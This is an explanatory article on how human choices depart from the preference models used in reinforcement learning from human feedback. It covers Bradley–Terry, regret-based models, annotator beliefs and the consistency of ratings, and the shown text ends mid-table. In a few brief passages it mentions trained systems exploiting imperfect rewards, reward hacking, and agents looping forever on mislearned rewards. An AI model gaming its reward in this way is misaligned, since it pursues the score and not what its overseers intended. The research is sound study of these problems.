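# Why human choices depart from preference models, and what this does to reward learning

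## What does a preference model assume about the person choosing?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on human judgements. People called annotators compare the system's outputs, usually two at a time, and an algorithm fits a scoring function, called a reward model, to their choices. The system then learns to produce outputs that score well. RLHF suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can write down, such as a helpful answer or a well-executed backflip. It is a standard stage in training language models.

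A preference model links the choices to the scores. It is a formula for the probability that a person picks one option over another, given how much that person values each. The algorithm receives only the choices and uses the formula to infer the values. If people choose in a way that the formula does not describe, the algorithm can infer the wrong values no matter how much data it has. Statisticians call this mismatch between the formula and people's behavior misspecification.

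### From a comparison to a trained system

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that later work follows. The researchers trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them the game score or any other ready-made reward. A contractor read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and the contractor typically spent three to five seconds on a pair. The contractor could pick a clip, mark the two as equal, or decline to compare them. The algorithm recorded a pick as 1 for the chosen clip and 0 for the other, recorded a tie as one half for each, and discarded pairs that the contractor could not compare.

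A neural network then assigned a reward to every step of a clip, and training adjusted the network until the summed rewards predicted the recorded choices. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to maximize the predicted reward, and the agent's behavior provided new clips to compare. The contractors judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

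*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes much the same steps for language models. The options are two responses to the same prompt. The reward model is often itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. In the final stage, the language model being trained maximises that number minus a penalty for moving too far from its earlier version, because a model that optimises an imperfect reward without such a limit tends to exploit the imperfections. Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, skips the separate reward model but fits the same kind of formula to the same kind of data.

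The formula is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two options. Then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. To fit the rewards, the algorithm minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the choice the person made:

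loss = −[μ(A) log P(A over B) + μ(B) log P(B over A)], summed over all comparisons

Here μ(A) and μ(B) are the recorded labels, 1 and 0 for a clear pick.

| Reward gap in favour of A | Probability of choosing A | Loss if the person chooses A | Loss if the person chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

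The loss is ordinary logistic regression and by itself assumes nothing about human psychology. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that it is incomplete until someone specifies P, the probability that the annotator prefers one option to the other. Specifying P means adopting a theory of how the annotator chooses, whether or not the designer thinks of it as one.

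The table can also be read in reverse, from choices to reward gaps. If 73 people out of 100 choose A, the best-fitting gap is about 1; if 88 do, it is about 2. The estimated size of a reward difference therefore depends entirely on how often people choose the other option. Few pairs get a hundred votes in practice, so the network has to pool evidence across similar pairs. Anything besides the reward difference that makes choices more or less consistent will distort the estimate.

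### Temperature

Many versions of the formula divide the reward gap by a number called the temperature. A high temperature brings every choice closer to 50/50, while a temperature near zero describes an annotator who almost never picks the lower-reward option. A gap of 4 at temperature 2 gives the same 88% chance of picking the higher-reward option as a gap of 2 at temperature 1, so pairwise choices alone cannot separate the size of the gap from the temperature. An annotator who has a strong preference but answers carelessly can produce the same pattern of choices as a careful annotator whose preference is half as strong.

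Most designers set the temperature to 1 and let the scale of the fitted rewards account for any difference from the true value. Knox and colleagues do this too, because rescaling the reward has the same effect as changing the temperature as long as choices are not fully deterministic. They note that the scale does matter if the loss contains another term that depends on the size of the rewards. It also matters when a language model trains against a fixed drift penalty. Halving all the rewards then has the same effect on the final system as doubling the penalty, so careless labelling, which shrinks the fitted rewards, would leave the system closer to where it started. A single scale can also account for only one temperature. If some people or some kinds of pair are noisier than others, the fitted differences in reward have to be too large in some places and too small in others to compensate.

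### Where the formula came from

The idea of using inconsistent judgments to build a measurement scale dates to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. A person who compares the same two samples of handwriting on several occasions will sometimes change their verdict. Thurstone supposed that each sample produces an impression of quality that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. In the simplest version of the theory, the spread of those impressions is the unit of the scale.

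Thurstone derived the law for a single observer who judges every pair many times. Extending it to a group whose members each judge a pair once required a further assumption, which Thurstone thought safe if the group was "not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the specimens. RLHF data nearly always comes from a group rather than a single observer. Thurstone's *Three Psychophysical Laws* adds that judgements of this sort have no objective standard of correctness. The data therefore gives proportions of similar judgements rather than correct ones, which makes it awkward to speak of annotator "error".

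*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the Bradley–Terry formula to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 for rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. A later review by Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable uses of paired comparisons. Chess players determine the result of a game themselves, but in a taste test a separate person chooses between the items, and the formula has no term for that person.

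Thurstone's version and the Bradley–Terry model differ only in the shape of the noise. Thurstone used the normal distribution, while the Bradley–Terry model follows from a more lopsided one, the double exponential. For pairs, the two give almost identical predictions. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that other noise distributions also reproduce the Bradley–Terry probabilities for pairs exactly. A good fit to pairwise data is therefore weak evidence about how annotators form their judgments. Hamilton and colleagues collect more than twenty derivations of the Bradley–Terry formula, including one that selects it because it needs the fewest arithmetic operations. Several start from properties that a statistician would like a rating to have and require no observations of people choosing.

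### What Luce's axiom requires

The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce gave the formula its best-known foundation in 1959. His choice axiom requires that the odds of choosing coffee over tea stay the same whether or not milk is also available. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) restate Luce's theorem in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*. If every option has some chance of being chosen from any pair, the axiom holds exactly when each option has a fixed number and the probability of choosing it is proportional to the exponential of that number. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

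Annotators seldom see more than two options, so their data mostly test a weaker consequence, the product rule, under which odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 73% of the time (odds of 2.7 to 1) and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C at about 7.3 to 1, or 88% of the time, even if no one has compared the two. The rule also excludes cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

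In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu raised an objection that still applies to preference models that give each option a single number. Two recordings of the same piece of music differ in only a few details, so a listener may pick the better one quite reliably, even though both have about the same appeal against some other kind of music. A single number per option cannot express this. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous language models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their records against shared opponents implied 60.3%. In votes between versions of one model, the log-odds of the stronger version winning were 1.37 times what the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so a predicted 70% became about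 76%.

That figure drops to 1.21 when the analysis keeps all the ties, so its size is less certain than its direction. The result also doesn't transfer directly to reward models, because Arena gives each language model one score across all prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. Bakshi and colleagues offer the extension only as a hypothesis. It is still worrying, because RLHF often compares two samples from the same system, and few pairs of options are more like two recordings of one piece.

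### Descriptive, normative and prescriptive uses

A preference model can do three different jobs, and evidence that it does one well is little evidence that it does the others well. It can describe how people choose or, used normatively, set a standard for how they ought to choose. Luce in 1977 defended his choice axiom as a normative standard, a "canon of probabilistic rationality". Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues support this view by proving that people satisfy the axiom exactly when the options they ever pick are the best available under some consistent ranking and they break ties with consistent probabilities. Knox and colleagues use "normative" in a more practical sense, asking which model a designer would want people to follow, given how much their choices would then reveal about the reward.

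The prescriptive use of a preference model tries to make people's choices fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* by changing what annotators saw, how they were trained and what question they answered. They argue that such work would still be useful if a model described people's choices perfectly, because a designer may want choices that follow a different model from which an algorithm can learn faster or with stronger guarantees.

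Reward learning puts the formula into the loss as a description of how people choose, and a proof that the axiom is rational does not support that use. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert makes a similar complaint about von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which derives a single utility function from a few conditions on a person's preferences. Lambert argues that annotators meet essentially none of these conditions, because their preferences drift, depend on framing, can run in cycles, and have many dimensions that the label reduces to one. The lecture does not report how often these departures occur, which matters because a formula can describe people inaccurately and still predict their choices well enough to be useful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, defends the Bradley–Terry model on roughly these grounds, as a deliberately minimal approximation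 that makes no claim about what human values are like.

### Sorting the sources of the gap

Technical accounts tend to list the assumptions in formal terms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, has transitive preferences, a single scalar reward, dependence on reward differences alone, and no annotator effects. Read as claims about a person, they come to something like this:

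- The person has a settled reward function before the question arrives, and answering only reveals it.
- The person compares the options by the quantity that the designer had in mind.
- The person picks the worse option only by chance, and does so more often the closer the two options are.
- Any other annotator would have served equally well.

If A is better than B by 2 units of reward, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. If they choose it only 70% of the time, a learner that uses this model will estimate the gap as about 0.85 instead of 2. Quite different failures of the model's assumptions could produce this estimate.

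| Source of the gap | What happens | What would turn 88% into 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | People judge by something other than the assumed quantity, such as the quality of decisions instead of the reward collected | On the quantity they do judge by, the options differ by only 0.85 |
| Unstable views | People have no settled answer and form one on the spot | The same person favours A by 2 on about three occasions in four, and B by 2 on the other |
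| Lapses | Some answers ignore the options altogether | Nearly half of all answers are coin flips |
| Systematic confounders | Something irrelevant to the intended judgement pushes choices one way | B is longer, and its length counts for as much as 1.15 units of reward |
| Individual differences | People value different things | About three quarters of annotators favour A by 2, and the rest favour B by 2 |

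The learner records a gap of 0.85 in every case, but the right response depends on the cause. If the cause is lapses, A is still better by 2 for everyone, and lapses at a constant rate shrink the gaps between options without changing their order. Christiano and colleagues allowed for lapses in 2017 by assuming that 10% of answers were random, which keeps the predicted probability of any choice between 5% and 95%. A confounder is more dangerous because it can reverse the order. If B's length had counted for 3 units, the learner would have ranked B above A. If the cause is individual differences, there may be no single correct gap to recover. The categories also overlap. A tired annotator may stop reading and pick the longer answer, which is both a lapse of attention and a confounder.

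Better formulas can reduce some of this, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that an improved model still leaves "some gap between the preference model and actual human preferences", which they attribute to individual differences and to confounding factors that are hard to model. The models compared in their experiments differ only in the quantity people are assumed to judge by, so choosing the best one could correct the assumption in the first row of the table but would leave the other four unchanged.

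## What do people judge when they compare two courses of action?

The Bradley–Terry model needs a number for each option. When the options are segments, meaning short stretches of an agent's behaviour, that number could reflect an annotator's judgement of the reward the agent collects, the position it ends in, or the quality of its decisions. Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 that people judge the collected reward, and most later work has done the same. The best human data suggests that people give the agent's final position almost as much weight.

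### Three ways to score a segment

The definitions need two quantities from reinforcement learning. V*(s) is the total reward an agent can expect from situation s onwards if it acts as well as possible. Q*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a in s and acts as well as possible after that. For a segment that starts in s₀, ends in sₙ and collects one reward per step:

partial return = sum of the rewards in the segment

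change in expected return = partial return + V*(sₙ) − V*(s₀)

regret = sum over the steps of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

Change in expected return measures how much the agent's total prospects improve or worsen over a segment. Regret measures how much worse the agent's decisions are than the best ones available, so it is zero for a segment in which every decision is optimal and positive for any other. Either quantity gives a preference model when the difference between its values for two segments is used in the logistic formula. The sign is reversed for regret because lower regret is better.

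In an example adapted from Knox and colleagues, every step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away, so V* at the start is −5. One segment moves two steps towards the goal and the other moves two steps away from it.

| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| V* at the end | −3 | −7 |
| Change in expected return | −2 − 3 + 5 = 0 | −2 − 7 + 5 = −4 |
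| Regret | 0 | 4 |

If people judge by partial return, they should choose each segment half the time. If they judge by regret or change in expected return, they should choose the walk towards the goal with probability 1 / (1 + e^−4), or about 98%. Partial return can also rank segments in the wrong order. Suppose one car is speeding at a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another scrapes the wall and gets away. Only the scrape has been penalised so far, so partial return is higher for the car that is about to crash.

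If the result of every action is certain, regret is the change in expected return with the opposite sign, because the values of the intermediate situations cancel out. If the two segments also start in the same situation and run until the task is over, partial return gives the same predictions as both. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this equivalence by having simulated annotators compare whole runs of a task, so a wrong choice of preference model cannot distort the results.

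Regret and change in expected return can rank two courses of action differently when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has one chance in a thousand of paying 100, so that buying it loses 0.9 on average. An annotator sees one agent buy a ticket and win, and another keep its money. The winner scores 99 higher on both partial return and change in expected return. The agent that kept its money has 0.9 less regret, so under the regret model the annotator has a 71% chance of choosing it. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which way they do. The difference matters a good deal to a designer, because rewarding lucky winners teaches an agent to buy tickets.

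### The delivery game

Knox and colleagues built a simple game to find out which quantity people use. A van crosses a ten-by-ten grid to make a delivery worth $50. Each move costs $1 in fuel, or $2 on brick. Coins earn $1, roadblocks cost $1, and hitting a sheep ends the game with a $50 loss. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, learned the rules by playing. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every segment and check which better predicted the choices. The game involves no chance, so the study cannot separate regret from change in expected return.

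The researchers dropped 58 of the 143 participants who did badly on a comprehension quiz and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50, about a third of the participants, made 1,812 choices over 1,245 distinct pairs. The results therefore come from trained annotators who passed both checks.

| Preference model | Mean loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
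|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Freely weighted | 0.548 | 58% |

The freely weighted model fits a separate weight to partial return, the value of the end position and the value of the start position. When the weights are scaled so that partial return has a weight of 1, the end position has a weight of 0.94 and the start position −0.53. Under the regret model these two weights would be 1 and −1, and under the partial return model both would be 0. So participants cared about where the van ended up nearly as much as about the money it made on the way, but they adjusted for where it started only about half as much as the regret model predicts. Their choices were also much noisier than the unscaled formula implies. If the fitted weights carried over to the earlier example, people would choose the walk towards the goal about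 78% of the time instead of 98%.

The regret model removes only 17% of the loss that coin-flipping would give, and free weights raise this to 21%. No model could remove all of the remaining loss. If people picked the better segment exactly three times in four on every pair, even a model that knew this would have a loss of 0.56. But most pairs received only one or two answers, so nobody can tell from this data how much of the remaining loss comes from inconsistency and how much from something systematic that regret misses. The improvement from free weights shows that at least a little is systematic. Allowing for a constant share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done, improved none of the models, though the two checks had presumably removed many of the people who answered at random.

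The researchers deliberately showed people many pairs for which partial return and regret predict different choices. This makes the test sensitive, but it probably makes the advantage of regret look larger than it would on an ordinary set of pairs. The more robust finding is that, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people's choices still correlated with the change in the value of the van's position, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

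Knox and colleagues then used each model to learn rewards from the choices, and worked out the best way to play for those rewards. With about 180 choices or more, both models always led to near-optimal play. With between 18 and 90, the regret model did so more often, so on these figures its main advantage is that it needs fewer choices.

Partial return did that well only with extra data, however. The rewards it learned from the first 1,437 choices made the van play far worse than at random, scoring −12.7 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect. Regret scored 0.999 on the same choices. The researchers then collected a second batch with pairs they expected to help partial return, and the later results include those pairs.

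### What unlimited data would reveal

The failure occurred because the two segments in each pair in the first batch contained the same number of ordinary moves. Adding $2 to the reward for every move would therefore raise both partial returns equally and leave every predicted choice unchanged. It would also turn a $1 cost per move into a $1 gain, so the best plan would be to drive around forever. Segments that end early fix the problem, but only if the designer also assumes that annotators value the time after the end at exactly zero.

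More data of the same kind would not have helped. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited choices over every possible pair of segments, made according to the model, are enough to recover the best behaviour. They prove that partial return can fail this test in two other situations. If segments are a single step long, the choices don't show how much the person discounts future rewards. And if people choose without noise, the choices may not show whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose a gamble has even odds of winning some amount or losing 10, and a safe option pays 0. The gamble is worthwhile if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who always picks the higher partial return will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases. An inconsistent person's choices would reveal more, because how often they reverse depends on the difference in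 partial return, but only if their errors follow the assumed formula.

Regret passes the test because a segment has zero regret exactly when every decision in it is optimal, so the segments that no others beat show the best action in every situation. Regret also did better with limited data when Knox and colleagues trained each model on simulated choices generated by that same model. With 30 choices, regret led to near-optimal play in 83 of 100 random grids, compared with 73 for partial return. With 3,000 choices, the figures were 96 and 91.

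This argument concerns which model a designer should want people to follow. It depends on annotators recognising an optimal decision when they see one, which is least likely in the tasks where people most need a machine's help. Regret also takes a lot of computation, because every change to the learned reward changes the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues used an approximation that worked for a reward with six features, and they list scaling it up as an open problem. *SP3O* (2026) proposes an intermediate model that takes some account of the future but needs less knowledge of how the environment works.

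### When regret looks like reward

Many systems that assume partial return still work well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. In the earlier example, people who judge by regret choose the walk towards the goal 98% of the time. An algorithm that assumes partial return has to fit these choices with rewards for individual steps. It can do so by giving each step towards the goal 0 and each step away −2, although the true reward for both is −1. The algorithm has then learned the advantage of each action, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is the regret of a single decision with its sign reversed.

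If a reward model learns the advantages exactly, mistaking them for rewards does no harm. The best action in any situation has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so an agent that maximises the total takes the best action each time. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) relies on this equivalence. The agent may even learn faster, because it finds out at once whether an action was good, without waiting for the consequences. In simulations by Knox and colleagues (2023), a standard learning algorithm needed less experience when trained on the learned advantages than on the true reward.

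Treating advantages as rewards can go wrong when the advantages are estimated with error. Choices determine only the differences between advantages, so all the estimates can be slightly too high or too low. If the estimates around some loop add up to more than zero, the agent will repeat that loop forever. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the agent will try to end the task even when it should continue. Treating advantages as rewards gave a different result from taking the action with the highest advantage in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and the rule about loops predicted which method would do better in 73 of those 75. Adding segments that continue past the end of the task at zero reward moved the estimates closer to the right level but did not fully correct them. The runs used small grids and simulated annotators, so the low rate of disagreement between the two methods may not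 hold elsewhere.

Advantages also transfer badly to changed environments. If someone builds a wall across the grid, a reward of −1 per step is still correct, but an advantage of −2 for stepping back may no longer be, because stepping back may now be the quickest way round.

### Why the difference mostly disappears for chatbots

When annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, x, standard training treats each answer as a single action with nothing after it. The regret of answer A is then V*(x) − r(A), and the regret of answer B is V*(x) − r(B). Subtracting A's regret from B's gives r(A) − r(B), the same difference as under partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore expect their work on shifting people from one preference model to another to matter most for longer tasks.

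A clarifying question gives the user nothing yet, but it may lead to a much better answer on the next turn. Knox and colleagues noted in 2023 that systems such as ChatGPT held conversations of many turns after training that, in effect, gave later turns no weight. They suggest a more charitable reading, in which annotators already consider how well an answer sets up the rest of the conversation. The reward model would then have learned advantages, and choosing the highest-scoring answer would be the right policy for the whole conversation. The code would be the same under either reading. The paper offers no data on how chatbot annotators judge, so this is a coherent interpretation more than a finding.

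The models also make different predictions when people judge unfinished work. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that someone who reads part of a chain of reasoning imagines how it will probably continue and compares that with the best alternative. The reader can therefore prefer a promising start that has not yet earned any reward, and reject a start they expect to go wrong. The paper also notes that many recent studies use automatic annotators for this kind of data, and a theory of human judgement may not apply to them.

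### Beliefs about the agent

Regret compares each decision with the best one available, assuming perfect play afterwards. But a shortcut along a cliff edge is a good choice only for a driver who can stay on the road. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that people judge an action by what they expect this particular agent to do next. Their model keeps the regret formula but calculates its values from the behaviour the annotator expects instead of from perfect play.

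They tested this with a driving simulator. One group first watched a video of a car that obeyed traffic laws and overtook safely, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, but both drove legally. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

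People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe car did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the crashes would be more cautious about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis kept only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, and the videos could have affected confidence too.

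Participants who had seen the crash video also wrote less favourable comments about the car's skills, as scored by GPT-4. This suggests that the video changed their beliefs about the car rather than simply making them nervous about driving, though it does not prove that those beliefs caused the change in choices.

For training, the ideal belief is an accurate one about what the agent will be able to do afterwards, which may fall well short of perfection. Dandekar and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a mistaken belief that misjudges an action's value by δ lowers the agent's expected return by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 could cost up to 10. They also simulated agents that acted at random some of the time on a grid with cliffs:

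| Agent acts at random | Return if annotators assume no random actions | Return if annotators assume the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% of the time | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% of the time | −8.45 | −7.36 |

The clumsier agents did better when annotators had accurate beliefs about their control, because annotators who expected perfect control taught them to walk too near the edge. At 10%, however, the optimistic annotators produced the better agent, even though the theory treats accurate beliefs as ideal.

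### Beliefs about the world

People can also be wrong about how the environment works. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes someone who wants a robot to reach some treasure and believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. This person will approve of a robot that heads for the left edge. An algorithm that assumes people choose based on regret, and correctly models the edge as a dead end, can explain the choice only by inferring that the person wants the robot to go there.

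Their alternative scores a segment by its bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(sₙ)

V is what the person believes the end position is worth, rightly or wrongly. The algorithm fits the reward and V together, so the false belief about the edge goes into V and doesn't distort the reward. It can separate the two because V cancels when two segments end in the same place, so comparisons between such segments depend only on the reward. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method recovers the person's goals if a reward function can express those goals and the person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. They also work out what happens, given unlimited data, when the algorithm assumes the wrong model.

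| People choose by | Goals recovered if the algorithm assumes partial return | If it assumes regret | If it assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest of the three assumptions compared here, partly because it reduces to partial return when V is zero everywhere. Assuming regret is riskier because at least one action in every situation must have zero regret. Suppose that staying in a good place gives a small negative reward, while leaving gives zero reward but leads to a bad place with a large negative reward on every later step. People who judge single steps by partial return will favour leaving, and an algorithm that assumes regret will learn that leaving is the right decision.

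The algorithm needs more data. Marklund and Van Roy tested it with simulated people on a grid of only 25 squares. When the two segments being compared never ended in the same place, it took about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error in the reward down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs that ended in the same place sped up learning. The algorithm recovered the same reward from a simulated person with correct beliefs as from one who thought the grid wrapped around.

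*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts the same formula, but there is little evidence that it describes people. Marklund and Van Roy point out that the rewards Christiano and colleagues learned in 2017 seemed to include anticipated reward, which counts against pure partial return but is also consistent with models other than theirs. The delivery game comes closer to testing the formula. Knox and colleagues tried a version of bootstrapped return with correct values for the end positions, and regret did as well or better at producing good play. Their participants gave the starting position about half the weight that regret requires, whereas bootstrapped return gives it none, so they seem to have been somewhere between the two models. When both segments start in the same position, its value cancels out, and this difference between the models no longer affects the choice.

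## Do people give the same answer twice?

The preference models compared so far differ on which quantity people judge by, but all of them assume that each person has a settled view, which their choices reveal. One way to test this is to ask the same person the same question again. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who chooses A 88% of the time (a reward gap of 2) will give matching answers on two separate occasions 79% of the time, because they will choose A twice with probability 0.88² and B twice with probability 0.12². With a gap of 1 the figure is 61%, and with no gap it is 50%. Changed answers alone are therefore not evidence against the model. But the model does require the 88% to stay the same whatever the day, the wording or the annotator's mood.

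### Answers without a settled preference

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no view on the question. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that people's answers to some political questions correlated little with their own earlier answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that non-attitudes also occur in RLHF. People without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change greatly when a "don't know" option is offered.

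If people without a view pick at random, their answers shrink the learned gap in reward between the options, just as lapses of attention do. But asking them to concentrate would not help, because they have no view to report.

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, based on the considerations it brings to mind. The classic evidence is a 1971 study of gambles by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. People would choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had turned down. If each gamble had a single value to a person, their choices and prices would rank the gambles the same way. Slovic later argued that people often have no complete ranking of their options and build one when asked. An annotator who chooses between two chatbot answers may likewise be expressing real values, but which values count most depends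 on what the annotator is thinking about at the time. The learned reward then reflects the circumstances of the annotation task, and the same people might want something else in other circumstances.

People can also give consistent answers while judging different things. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical, and repeating the question would not reveal the difference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and their ratings stayed highly stable when they saw a pair again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. But different annotators agreed only weakly about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Either different readings of "similar in meaning" or differences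 of opinion could explain this. The wording of instructions can also affect agreement. In earlier work cited by *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72 on a similar scale, even though the annotators confirmed that the task was the same.

### Repeating the same choice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small, direct test of whether people repeat their choices between chatbot answers. Participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries. The model had access to personal facts about them when it wrote one answer but not the other. Three days later, ten people repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly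 better.

If every pair had the same reward gap, 68% agreement would mean that people chose their usual favourite 80% of the time, which implies a gap of about 1.4. This may understate their consistency, because people could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been moves to a tie instead of reversals. Strong preferences were more stable, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, but with so few comparisons the difference between 74% and 59% could easily be chance. The researchers acted on this difference by building their reward model only from "much better" answers, which left 291 of the 821 judgements that had passed their quality checks.

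Moral choices seem to behave similarly. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked people on ten occasions over two weeks which of two patients should receive a kidney, changing only the order of the patients and their features. People's answers were less stable on the comparisons they found difficult. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeated six such choices twice within each of five sessions, which helps distinguish two kinds of change that a standard reward model would treat as noise. Someone who changes their answer within a session is probably unsure, while someone who answers consistently within each session but differently in later ones has probably changed their mind.

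### Near-repeats in two datasets

RLHF datasets seldom record the same person answering the same question twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for near-repeats. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 1,500 people talking to 21 language models. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a number from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The prompts ranged from benign to plainly harmful, and many were borderline. Both datasets contain ratings rather than choices, so a person can change a score a good deal without changing which of two answers they prefer.

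To find near-repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts that have similar meanings. They kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where no one rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the score changes in each dataset.

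| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% |

Many of these differences are reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs involved identical replies, and different replies can reasonably get different scores. The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of the seven, one prompt was worse than the other. In one of these four, one prompt was about how to win the trust of children under 12, and the other was about 14- to 16-year-olds. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers also considered worse.

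The PRISM rate is also uncertain because an appendix reports 43,933 similar pairs at the same threshold, instead of 683, with 55% of them inconsistent. The larger pool probably includes different models' replies to the same prompt, which people were supposed to score differently.

The three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent make a better test.

| Subject of the two prompts | Mean harm rating, first wording | Mean harm rating, second wording | People whose scores differed by more than 30 |
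|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

People answered the harmless question consistently. On the app question, more than a fifth changed their ratings by over 30 points, but they moved in both directions and the average barely changed, so a designer could remove most of this noise by averaging. Averaging would not remove the 15-point drop between the two reactor prompts. One annotator rated one of them 100 and the other 0. One researcher decided which pairs counted as equivalent, and the reactor prompts may not be. The first mentions ignoring alarms, while the second is about how to maximise power output, which sounds more like a legitimate engineering aim.

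### The 44 repeated ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 cases in which one person had twice rated the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. The two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The researchers read each case and judged what could explain the difference.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" |
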